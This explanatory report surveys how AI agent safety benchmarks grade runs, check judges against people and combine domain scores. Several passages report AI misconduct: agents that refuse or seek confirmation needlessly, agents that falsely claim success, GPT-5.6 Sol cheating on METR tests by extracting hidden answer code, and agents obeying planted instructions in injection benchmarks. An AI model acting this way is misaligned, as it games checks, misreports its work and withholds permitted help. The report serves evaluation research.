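Another way to deal with incapacity is to test an agent only on tasks it can do. *OSGuard* (2026) adds a danger to desktop tasks that its agent completes in their original form. The agent reached the goal safely in 62.2% of runs and unsafely in 37.8%, so no run counted as safe because the agent failed the task. However, agents with different abilities would need different sets of tasks, which would make them harder to compare.

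### Agents that refuse or keep asking

An agent can also avoid harm by declining work it could do safely, which researchers call over-refusal. Benchmarks differ widely in how they grade it. *BARC-Bench* (2026) is meant mainly to measure how often agents cause harm, so it passes an agent that stops to ask the user for a decision, provided the agent has not already done something unsafe. An assistant that responded to every request by asking the user for a decision would therefore get a perfect score.

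That assistant would do badly on the *Workerville* (2026) criterion for agents that deliver less than the user asked for. A shortfall is acceptable only if the agent could not do the work, the task required approval, or the agent justifiably refused an unsafe part, reported this honestly and finished the rest. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) also separates justified refusals from unnecessary ones, and uses a model as judge when fixed checks on policy and authorisation are inconclusive.

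Over-refusal tests designed for chatbots are not a good substitute because, as *AgentBoundary* (2026) points out, they don't measure whether an agent uses the tools it has permission to use. For example, an assistant might agree to pay the mill but then ask for confirmation at every step.

The stricter treatment seems better for a deployed assistant. A bakery owner who has to confirm every invoice saves little time.

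### The Singapore and Korea test

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea have made the most direct case for scoring capability and safety separately. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes the institutes' joint June 2026 test of whether agents leak sensitive data during routine work, with no attacker involved.

Each institute designed six tasks. In one, the agent welcomes new employees using files that also contain their predecessors' passwords and health information. In another, it writes public help pages based on internal support tickets. The institutes tested three models, which they call A, B and C, on two test systems that they had built independently. Each model attempted every task ten times on each system, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth model played the user and judged the runs. Each task had between 5 and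 15 yes-or-no criteria, some for correctness and some for safety.

The agents met 74% to 94% of the correctness criteria and 80% to 100% of the safety criteria, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the test system. But they were fully correct and fully safe in only 15.0% to 58.3% of runs because, as in ShellBench, one unmet criterion was enough to fail a run.

Correctness and safety scores diverged sharply on some tasks. In one, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not reveal. In Singapore's runs, models A and C met every correctness criterion every time but were never fully safe. Model B was fully safe every time but met slightly fewer of the correctness criteria.

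The order of two models also reversed when runs had to be correct as well as safe. When Korea ran the Singapore tasks, model A was fully safe in 56.7% of runs and model C in 47.5%. But C was both fully safe and fully correct in 26.7% of runs, and A in 15.0%. A buyer who looked only at safety would choose A over C.

The institutes also had to decide what to do when an agent never reached the risky step. If it sends no email, there is no way to tell whether it would have left the health information out. They marked such criteria as not applicable, left them out of the safety rate and reported how many there were. In Korea's runs of the Korean tasks, this applied to 16 of A's 350 safety criteria and 67 of C's. The published counts are enough to work out what other rules would have done:

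| Treatment of untested safety criteria | Model A | Model C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the institutes did | 83.8% | 80.2% | 3.6 points |
| Counted as met | 84.6% | 84.0% | 0.6 points |
| Counted as not met | 80.0% | 64.9% | 15.1 points |

Leaving out the criteria that C didn't reach is the fairest of these options, but it can still inflate C's score, because the criteria it did reach may have been easier. A similar problem affects runs that a judge can't resolve. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) leaves such runs out of its unsafe rate if the judge has found no other violation, so the rate may omit some of the most ambiguous cases.

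The two test systems gave different results even though they used the same scenarios, scoring criteria and judge model. On the Singapore tasks, B was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of runs on Singapore's system but 35.0% of runs on Korea's. Grading rules therefore only partly explain why scores differ.

### What different judges catch

A benchmark can grade a run by applying rules, by asking a model to read the record of the run, or by using a state-based judge, which inspects what the agent left behind, such as files, database entries and bank balances. These methods can overlap, since either a rule or a model can inspect the final state.

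Rule-based graders can reliably catch the faults their rules cover, but they miss other types. The rule checker in *trajectory-judge* (2026) caught every fault of four types and none of two others. With an added rule for one of the missing types, the checker caught all 50 of those faults, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 agent runs that the original rules had passed. The new rule required a fixed sequence of steps, and agents can presumably do some tasks in more than one order.

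*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared grading by rules and by AI models with expert labels on 1,302 runs by web agents. Experts agreed with 83.8% of the successes marked by the benchmarks' own rules (the rules' precision). But the rules counted only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful (their recall), so they made agents look less capable than they were. Model judges caught more of the successes, but none had a precision above 70%.

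The judges were much worse at spotting side effects, such as buying several things when the user wanted one. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini flagged a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time. Newer models are probably better at this, but a benchmark that relied on this judge would have wrongly flagged many harmless runs.

Rules can also do better than a more recent model at catching clearly defined violations. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes 125 rules forbidding actions such as emailing someone the task never authorised. Across more than 2,000 runs by five models, the rules found 27 safety violations. Gemini 3 Flash, given the full transcript and the grading code, missed 12 of them. When the researchers also gave it the server's logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. Human reviewers who did not know which system had flagged each case agreed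 with the rules' results on all 12.

This is good evidence that models apply strict rules unreliably, but not that the rules detect most violations, because the 27 could not include a violation nobody had anticipated.

In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) tested how the evidence a judge sees affects which harms it catches. They built two judges with the same model and the same definitions of harm. One read the record of the agent's actions and messages, and the other inspected the files and data the agent left behind. Both judges caught 66 of the 127 real harms. The judge that inspected the files and data caught 33 that the other missed, the judge that read the record caught 10 that the other missed, and both missed 18.

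The record of an agent's actions and the final state can each miss failures. If an agent sends a presentation to a mailing list as its user asked, the record looks routine, and only the membership list shows that an outsider is on it. The final state may show nothing when an agent obeys a planted instruction that changes no files. A deletion can also go unnoticed there, because a deleted file may look the same as one that never existed.

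Model judges can also accept an agent's false claim that it succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five models could distinguish real successes from runs in which the agent only claimed success. On customer-service tasks from the tau2-bench benchmark, no judge scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even with the complete task specification. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which judges miss real successes because the change does not show on the final screenshot.

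The judge in the Singapore and Korea test was better at catching false reports. For example, it flagged an agent's email that mentioned an attached handbook when there was no attachment. This was probably because the judge had the agent's tool calls and answered narrow factual questions, such as whether an email contained an API key, instead of broad ones, such as whether it contained anything sensitive. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) also suggests that narrow factual questions are easier for model judges. They agreed closely with people about which files a coding agent had read, but struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions over a long log.

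### Measuring agreement with people

Publishers usually check a model judge by having people label a sample of runs. The simplest measure is the share of the judge's labels that match the human labels, but this can be misleading when most runs are safe. If people label 90 of 100 runs safe, a judge that calls every run safe agrees with them 90% of the time but misses all 10 unsafe runs.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

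$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each side uses each label. For the useless judge, both are 0.9, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports kappa alongside precision and recall for a judge of 250 tasks, which is good practice because precision reflects false alarms and recall reflects missed violations. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports kappas of 0.72 and 0.82 for its judge on runs by two models. Each is based on only 25 cases, so a couple of different labels would change it noticeably.

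Human graders also disagree with each other. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two annotators independently labelled each of 160 runs as safe or unsafe and agreed on 80.0%. The model judge's labels matched an individual annotator's 78.1% of the time, about as often as the annotators matched each other. On the runs where both annotators agreed, its label differed from theirs 14.8% of the time.

In the Singapore and Korea test, people agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the criteria they checked in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. For whole runs in Singapore, agreement fell to 91.7%, because a single disputed criterion puts the whole run in dispute.

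One of the disputes also involved an agent's incapacity. The agent had to summarise software issues without revealing the secrets they contained, but it read only the issues' titles. The judge gave it credit for keeping the secrets out of its summary, while the human reviewer said the agent had never been tested on this.

### The same answers under five scorers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether changing only the scorer changes the results. They used five benchmarks of harmful answers, all based on the usage policies of major AI providers. They separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer (the judge model and its instructions, scale and threshold), then tried all 25 combinations of prompts and scorer on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that same answer.

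The scores differed most on answers to prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark. Its own scorer rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while the other four rated about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost anything that resembles an answer as unsafe, while the most lenient scorer, from JailbreakBench, requires specific harmful details.

Changing the scorer generally shifted a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The typical spread in that rate (the median standard deviation) was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 points across prompt sets. However, the scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

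The rankings were fairly stable at the extremes. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest models, but a model specialised for finance ranged across nine of the 13 places, even after the researchers excluded the ForbiddenQuestions scorer. How closely the benchmarks agreed also depended on the type of harm. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.84 for fraud and 0.29 for privacy, so one privacy score is a weak basis for buying an assistant.

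The experiment tested single answers from language models, not agents, and it can't separate the effect of the judge model from the effects of its instructions or threshold. The problem may well be worse for agents, because their graders must also decide how to treat blocked attempts, unfinished tasks and harm that the agent later repairs.

### When the agent cheats

Graders also have to decide what to do when an agent reaches the goal by breaking the rules of the test. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

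METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is a measure of capability, not of trustworthiness. It is the length of software task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

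| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's usual rule counts cheating runs as failures, which puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting those runs as successes makes the model's estimated time horizon more than 20 times as long. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust, and it concluded partly from other benchmark results that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

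The estimate is so sensitive partly because METR has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so grading a few attempts differently can change the estimate substantially. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

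Cheating on a benchmark is itself evidence about an agent's trustworthiness. If an agent passes a test by extracting hidden answers, a judge that checks only the result will record a success. Marking the run as a failure would make the agent look merely incompetent, so a buyer couldn't learn from either score that it broke the rules. A benchmark can report cheating separately, but only if someone checks the logs for it.

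## What happens when results from several domains become one number?

Once a judge has graded every run, a publisher may want to combine the results from all the domains into one score. Suppose two agents have done tasks in email, coding, health and payments, and each domain score is the percentage of tasks the agent handled properly. Agent A scores 95 in email, coding and health but only 55 in payments. Agent B scores 84 in all four. When the publisher chooses a formula to rank them, it also decides whether A's strength in three domains makes up for its weakness in payments, even if nobody discusses that decision.

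### Formulas and what they allow an agent to offset

In the formulas below, $x_i$ is an agent's score in domain $i$, $n$ is the number of domains, and $w_i$ is the weight of domain $i$. The weights are positive and add up to 1.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i.$$

A gets 85 and B gets 84. A point gained in any domain makes up for a point lost in any other, so A's three 11-point leads (33 points in all) outweigh its 29-point deficit in payments.

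The weighted mean lets some domains count for more:

$$M_w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i.$$

When a benchmark weights its domains, a high score in one can still fully offset a low score in another, but the weights change how many points that takes. If payments has twice the weight of email, an agent needs two extra points in email to make up for one lost in payments.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

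$$G = \prod_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{w_i}.$$

With equal weights, A gets 82.9 and B gets 84. A strong score in one domain only partly offsets a weak score in another, and the lower the weak score, the harder it is to offset. An extra point in payments would raise A's total about 1.7 times as much as an extra point in email. A zero in any domain makes the total zero.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building country rankings, illustrates the difference between arithmetic and geometric means with a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another that scores 6 on each. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising one of the 1s to 2 would increase the first country's geometric mean by 19%, while raising one of the 6s to 7 would increase the second's by only 4%. A geometric mean therefore gives a government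 more reason to work on its weakest area, and it would give an agent's developer the same incentive.

This works only if the publisher takes the geometric mean of success rates, not failure rates. A's failure rates are 5%, 5%, 5% and 45%, and their geometric mean is 8.7%, against 16% for B. The lower failure rate now puts A comfortably ahead.

The minimum allows no offsetting at all:

$$m = \min_i x_i.$$

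A gets 55 and B gets 84. But an agent that scored 56 in every domain would also beat A, and that ranking is hard to defend if the customer mostly wants help with email.

Finally, a publisher can use a mean with a veto for critical failures. If $t_i$ is the lowest acceptable score in a critical domain and $c$ is a cap on the total, then

$$V = \begin{cases} M_w & \text{if } x_i \ge t_i \text{ in every critical domain,} \\ \min(M_w, c) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

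| Formula | Agent A | Agent B | Can strength offset weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 85 | 84 | Fully, point for point |
| Weighted mean, payments 70% | 67 | 84 | Fully, at a rate set by the weights |
| Weighted mean, payments 10% | 91 | 84 | Fully, at a rate set by the weights |
| Geometric mean | 82.9 | 84 | Partly |
| Minimum | 55 | 84 | No |
| Mean with veto (payments floor 60, cap 50) | 50 | 84 | Only above the floor |

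No choice of weights makes a weighted mean safe to use alone. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that, under any weights, one system can have a higher total than another but a lower score on a critical dimension. For example, if four domains have equal weight, an agent that scores 100 in three and 0 in payments gets a total of 75, which beats an agent that scores 74 in all four. The proof doesn't show how common such pairs are. If payments had 90% of the weight, the first agent would get 10 and could beat only agents with even lower totals. Still, the paper seems right to advise checking first that each system meets the critical requirements, and using a total only to rank those that do.

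### Weighting by use and by severity

A's mean of 85 gives each domain a quarter of the weight. If payments make up 70% of a customer's tasks, A's expected score is 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 95 = 67, and if they make up 10%, it is 91. B's is 84 in both cases. A scores higher than B whenever payments make up less than 27.5% of the tasks. So if all failures matter equally, the bakery owner, who mainly wants invoices paid, should prefer B, and a programmer who occasionally buys a software licence through the assistant should prefer A.

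They usually don't. Let $u_i$ be the share of tasks in domain $i$, $f_i$ the agent's failure rate there and $s_i$ the cost of a failure. The expected cost per task is

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i f_i s_i.$$

Suppose a failed payment does ten times as much harm as any other failure. Of every 100 tasks the programmer hands over, 10 are payments. A would fail 4.5 payments and 4.5 other tasks, for 49.5 units of harm. B would fail 1.6 payments and 14.4 other tasks, for 30.4 units. So B is the better choice for the programmer too, although it fails 16 tasks and A fails 9. B remains better as long as a failed payment does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as another failure.

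Even this is crude, because it assumes that every failure in a domain is equally serious. If most of A's failures in payments are missing receipts and most of B's are transfers to thieves, the order could change again. To account for this, the publisher would have to grade the severity of individual failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) does this by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity. It also leaves safety out of the overall average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still look good in an average.

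Hofer, Fischer and Baader (2026), in *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, explain how the security company Snyk does combine the two into one number. For each thing an attacker might want, such as stealing a password, they rate the impact from 0 to 9. They multiply the attack success rate by 2.5, cap the result at 1, and scale the product of likelihood and impact to a maximum of 1,000. The cap means that every success rate above 40% counts as fully realised risk, since an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. They then combine the risks $r_i$ by taking the root mean square, which gives extra weight to the worst ones:

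$$R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2}.$$

If A's and B's failure rates were attack success rates and every attack had the maximum impact, A's risks would be 125, 125, 125 and 1,000, and B's would all be 400. Lower is better, so A would do better on the arithmetic mean (344 against B's 400), but B would do better on the root mean square (400 against A's 512).

Hofer and colleagues chose this formula partly because of how it behaves when a new category is added. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Terra has risk scores of 228, 217 and 145 for gender, race and religious bias. If they added a fourth kind of bias with a score of 0, the mean would fall from 197 to 148, although the model had not changed. The root mean square would fall less, from 200 to 173. The maximum would stay at 228, but it can be the same whether a model has one severe problem or several.

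A total may also be of little use to a particular buyer. The same model has an overall risk score of 83, but it scores 152 as a chatbot, 108 as a personal assistant, 100 as a coding agent and 91 as an HR agent. The total is lower than all four because Hofer and colleagues combine categories of harm, not types of agent. A buyer who plans to use the model in one of these roles therefore needs the score for that role.

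### Who chooses the weights?

Customers differ in how they use an assistant and in how serious a given failure is for them, so a publisher who gives everyone the same ranking has to choose how to weight the domains. Many weight them equally. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) finds plain averages in two benchmarks. TrustLLM averages datasets to score parts of a dimension, which the paper accepts. The DecodingTrust leaderboard ranks models by their average across dimensions, which the paper objects to because that average doesn't account for what users care about.

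With equal weights, the mean also depends on how the builder divides the work into domains. If the builder of the four-domain benchmark split email into reading and sending, A would have four scores of 95 and one of 55, and its mean would rise to 87. If the builder instead split payments into invoices and refunds, and A scored 55 in both, A's mean would fall to 79 and B would lead. The OECD handbook warns about this effect and adds that equal weights can hide a lack of evidence for any choice of weights.

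There are more systematic methods for setting weights, but they give different results. Experts can divide 100 points among the indicators or compare the indicators in pairs, or the weights can be derived from statistical patterns in the data. When the OECD handbook applied several methods to an index of countries' technology, patents had a weight of 17% under a statistical method and 9% under pairwise comparison. South Korea ranked fifth with the statistical weights and second with the pairwise weights. The handbook concludes that weights are "essentially value judgements" whichever method produces them.

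The weights in *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* are an example of a choice with little published support. They combine two kinds of evidence about a single action, rather than scores from different domains. TrustBench scores an action before the agent carries it out, giving 30% of the weight to the agent's own confidence, corrected for past overconfidence or underconfidence, and 70% to checks such as whether the agent's sources exist and are up to date. An action with 95 for confidence and 55 for the checks would score 67. With the weights swapped, it would score 83, which might be enough to let it proceed without human approval.

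The paper calls the split empirical and justifies it by the greater reliability of the checks. In its experiment, the full system prevents far more harmful actions than confidence alone, so it makes sense to give the checks substantial weight. But the paper reports no results for other splits, such as 0.2 to 0.8. Developers can also change the weights for each field, so a score of 67 in medicine may not mean the same thing as a 67 in finance.

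*AgentCanary* (2026), a security benchmark, has a similar comparability problem. Its score combines whether harm occurred, whether the agent noticed the danger and whether it was useful, with the most weight on harm. If a task has no external danger to notice, the weight for noticing becomes zero. This is fairer than giving the agent a zero for noticing, but the totals for two tasks may then combine different components.

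Publishers can at least check whether the weights change the ranking. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), which covers robots and similar agents, has 22 adjustable weights and acknowledges that their default values have not been empirically calibrated. It recommends computing the ranking under at least three sets of weights and reporting any reversals. This takes almost no extra work once the runs are complete, and it would show that the order of A and B depends on the weight given to payments.

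*BenchScope* (2026) applied 10,000 random sets of weights to six capability benchmarks. The top model changed in 38% of trials, and 23 different models reached first place. With weights close to equal, the top model still changed in 12% of trials. The choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the weights did. The leaderboard had more than a thousand models, many of them presumably with close scores, so a ranking of a dozen agents may be more stable.

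### Stopping a good average from hiding a bad domain

Several benchmarks add a cap or penalty to a weighted mean. *AgentAudit* (2026) combines ten scores, but caps the total at 30 if security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or below. The cap would not affect agent A, whose 55 is well above the threshold. It also means that a tiny difference in one score can sharply change the total. If an agent scored 90 on everything except one of those three, and that one had a tenth of the weight, a 30 on it would give a total of 84, while a 29.9 would give a total of 30.

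*Willful Disobedience* (2026) avoids the sudden drop that a fixed cap creates by limiting the total to the lowest critical score. If payments were critical, A would get 55. *GroundEval* (2026) uses a penalty that grows with the rate of violations. An agent that breaks the rules half the time keeps a quarter of its score. Both approaches seem better than a fixed cap when there is no natural threshold, although someone still has to decide what is critical and how steep the penalty should be.

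Another option is to drop the total. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts a task as trusted only if it passes four checks: regrading confirms the result, the answer is based on evidence, the agent made no serious false claim about its work, and the result is stable across repeats. It also reports each check separately, because an unstable result and a false claim call for different responses.

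Raza and colleagues also report a profile, placing an agent in a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent) on each of eight dimensions. Their framework sets no default weights for combining the dimensions. If a decision requires a total, the evaluator must declare the weights before scoring and justify them for the intended use. This rules out the easiest form of manipulation, which is choosing the weights after seeing the scores.

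Three results override the normal bands. If at least 20% of an agent's actions are unsafe, its Safety band is 0 and the evaluator flags it as unsuitable for deployment under the tested conditions. If the agent seeks confirmation for fewer than 80% of the actions that need it, its Oversight band cannot exceed 1. If at least 40% of a benchmark is contaminated, meaning roughly that the model may have seen the test material in training, that benchmark's results don't count.

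These overrides apply to individual dimensions or benchmarks, not to a total. With equal weights, an agent in band 4 on seven dimensions and band 0 on Safety would still average 3.5 out of 4. Reporting that average without the deployment warning would omit the veto.

A veto can also miss a problem if it applies to pooled results. If all of A's failures were unsafe actions and the four domains had equal numbers of actions, A's unsafe rate would be 45% in payments but 15% overall. A would pass the 20% limit, as would B at 16%. The evaluator would need to apply the limit to each domain separately to catch A.

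The bands can change whether A or B leads. Raza and colleagues put success rates of 80% or more in band 4 and rates from 40% up to 60% in band 2. A would get 4, 4, 4 and 2, for an average of 3.5, and B would lead with an average of 4. But their framework uses different boundaries for metrics where lower is better. If the same results were expressed as failure rates, A would get 3, 3, 3 and 0 and lead with an average of 2.25, while B would get 2 throughout. The framework assigns each metric to one set of boundaries in advance, so an evaluator can't pick the more flattering version afterwards, but that assignment can still determine which ranks higher.

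### How a new agent can reverse the order of two others

Domain scores may not share a scale. One might be a success rate and another the amount of money lost, so publishers often rescale them before combining them. A common method, min-max normalisation, gives the best agent in each domain 100 and the worst 0:

$$z_i = 100 \times \frac{x_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i},$$

where $\min_i$ and $\max_i$ are the lowest and highest scores in domain $i$ among the agents tested.

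Suppose the publisher first tests only A and B, then adds agent C, which scores 40 in email, coding and health, and 70 in payments.

| Agent | Mean before rescaling | Rescaled mean without C | Rescaled mean with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 75 | 75 |
| B | 84 | 25 | 85 |
| C | 47.5 | Not tested | 13 |

Adding C moves B from 50 points behind A to 10 points ahead, even though C is worse than B in every domain and nobody has rerun A or B. With only two agents in the test, the 11-point gap between A and B in email was the whole range, so B got a 0. With C included, the range grows to 55 points and B gets 80.

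The publisher could prevent this by measuring every agent's distance from a fixed target, such as 99% of payments handled properly. Raza and colleagues use fixed boundaries for most metrics. For comparative metrics, such as how often a judge prefers one agent's work to another's, the band depends on which quarter of the pool the agent falls in. They require evaluators to record the version of the pool, so readers can at least tell when the comparison has changed.

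Using ranks instead of scores removes the problem of scale, but an agent's result still depends on which other agents are included. In an example from the OECD handbook, seven indicators rank four countries, and a country gets three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. The totals are 13, 12, 11 and 6. If the last country is removed and the other three are ranked again, with two points for each first place and one for each second, their totals become 6, 7 and 8, which reverses their order.

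Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, connect this problem to social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn individual preferences into a collective decision. They treat models as candidates and tasks as voters. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow then shows that no method of combining rankings can guarantee all of the following for every possible set of rankings of three or more models:

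- No single task always dictates the result.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.

The theorem doesn't apply to benchmarks that average scores, so Zhang and Hardt tested seven of those. They replaced some of the correct answers in a task with random ones, which keeps the order of the models within the task but shrinks the gaps between them. This amounts to giving the task less weight. They searched for the combination of replacements that most changed the overall ranking. On OpenLLM, a benchmark of six varied tasks, one model moved 45% of the way along the ranking even when at least half of the answers in every task stayed intact.

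The more a benchmark's tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more its overall ranking could move. The correlation was 0.96 or 0.77, depending on the measure of movement. For eleven benchmarks that combine ranks, where the change was to add weaker models, it was 0.61 or 0.50. These figures describe the worst changes the search could find, and ordinary updates would probably move the rankings less. But a multi-domain trust benchmark deliberately covers different kinds of work, so its publisher should expect this instability unless its domains rank agents similarly.

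*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Arrow's theorem requires a method to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real metrics tend to follow patterns. If they follow certain patterns, comparing each pair of models by a majority vote of the metrics gives a consistent order, and adding new models doesn't change the order of the existing ones. In one such pattern, the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric's scores peak at one model and fall with distance from it on either side.

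Gordienko and colleagues tested for this pattern in data on 57 subjects from HELM MMLU, a benchmark that records the speed and length of answers as well as their accuracy. The pattern held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, or about 41%. Without the pattern, majority votes can produce cycles. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of three metrics. Average ranks produced no cycles, but in 44 of the 57 subjects there were cases where adding one model changed the order of others.

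The test can show whether a consistent ranking is possible, but not whether that ranking is a good basis for trust. For example, A would beat B by three domains to one in a majority vote, even if A failed every payment.

### Is one number still worth having?

The OECD handbook lists several good reasons to combine results into one number, including easier interpretation, tracking progress and accountability to the public. A profile of eight dimensions in each of four domains has 32 entries per agent, and few hospital managers will compare 32 entries for each of ten products. Without a published total, buyers still have to weigh one domain against another when they choose an agent, whereas a formula lets other people inspect how the domains are weighted.

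A total works well when one agent is at least as good as another in every domain. B, for example, beats C on every formula in the first table. But A's mean is only one point above B's, which could be chance, and the two totals don't show a 29-point difference in payments.

When the mean is used to track progress, it can hide a decline in one domain. Suppose the next version of A scores 99 in email, coding and health and 47 in payments. Its mean rises from 85 to 86, so the developer can announce an improvement even though the agent now fails 53% of payments, up from 45%. The geometric mean falls slightly, from 82.9 to 82.2, and the minimum falls by eight points.

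Non-specialists probably have the most to gain and the most to lose from a single number. If the bakery owner chooses A because 85 is higher than 84, she gets an assistant that scores 67 on her own mix of work. She would do much better to rule out any agent below an acceptable score in payments, then compare totals weighted by her own use. A publisher could let her calculate these totals by printing the domain scores and asking what share of her tasks falls in each domain. A regulator's pass mark would cover bakeries, hospitals and software firms, which have different mixes of tasks, so separate minimum scores for the critical domains would suit it better than a total.

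## Can one safety benchmark stand in for another?

A total such as agent A's 85 may only summarise four separate results, or it may measure a general trait of trustworthiness that affects what the agent does in every domain. A general trait would be much more useful to a buyer, because good behaviour in email would then be some evidence of good behaviour with payments, and one well-made benchmark could replace several. Researchers can check for such a trait by comparing how different benchmarks rank the same models, since benchmarks that measure the same trait should produce roughly the same order.

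### What agreement between tests can show

Convergent evidence is similar results from different tests of the same property, and discriminant evidence is less similar results from tests of different properties. For example, if two tests of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads) rank models alike, that is convergent evidence for both tests. If a test of honesty ranks models exactly as a science quiz does, it lacks discriminant evidence and probably measures knowledge.

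Researchers usually compare two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ models without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation is +1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and near 0 when they are unrelated. With three models, swapping the last two in one ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so results from only a few models call for caution.

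### The same models on different benchmarks

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested whether a developer choosing a model could replace one agent-safety score with another. They ran the official versions of four benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025:

- **R-Judge** asks a model to read 571 records of agents' runs and decide whether each is unsafe.
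- **InjecAgent** plants an attacker's instruction in the text that a tool returns to the agent. The audit used 300 cases.
- **AgentHarm** asks the agent to carry out 44 harmful tasks. Its safety score here is one minus the average share of each harmful task that the agent completed.
- **AgentDojo** also plants instructions, in simulated workplaces. The audit used 100 cases from its Slack domain.

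Only five models have AgentDojo results, so the main comparison covers the 18 models with results on the other three benchmarks. The table lists six of them, with their ranks among the 18. Higher is better in every column. R-Judge specificity is the share of harmless records that the model labelled harmless.

| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent robustness | AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|---|
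| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.40 (15th) | 0.77 (11th) | 0.81 (2nd) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.80 (5th) | 0.34 (16th) | 0.35 (15th) |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 (14th) | 0.81 (9th) | 0.24 (18th) |

A developer who used only AgentHarm would choose Llama-3.1-8B, which is last on R-Judge and second to last on InjecAgent. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect an inability to complete the tasks, because a failed attempt at a harmful task counts as safe. On InjecAgent it produced usable output in only 116 of 300 cases, and its score of 0.32 is based on those cases alone. Counting the rest as safe would raise the score to 0.74, and counting them as successful attacks would lower it to 0.12.

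The correlation was +0.02 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm, +0.30 between R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. An unlucky choice of test items probably doesn't explain these low correlations. When Wang and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's items in half, the two halves ranked the models almost identically, with average correlations of at least 0.93. Each benchmark therefore gives consistent rankings, but they don't all measure the same thing.

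The audit also shows that comparing only a few models can mislead. Across the first seven models, the correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between recognising harmless work and refusing harmful work. The correlation disappeared with 18 models. About a quarter of random seven-model groups drawn from the 18 have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

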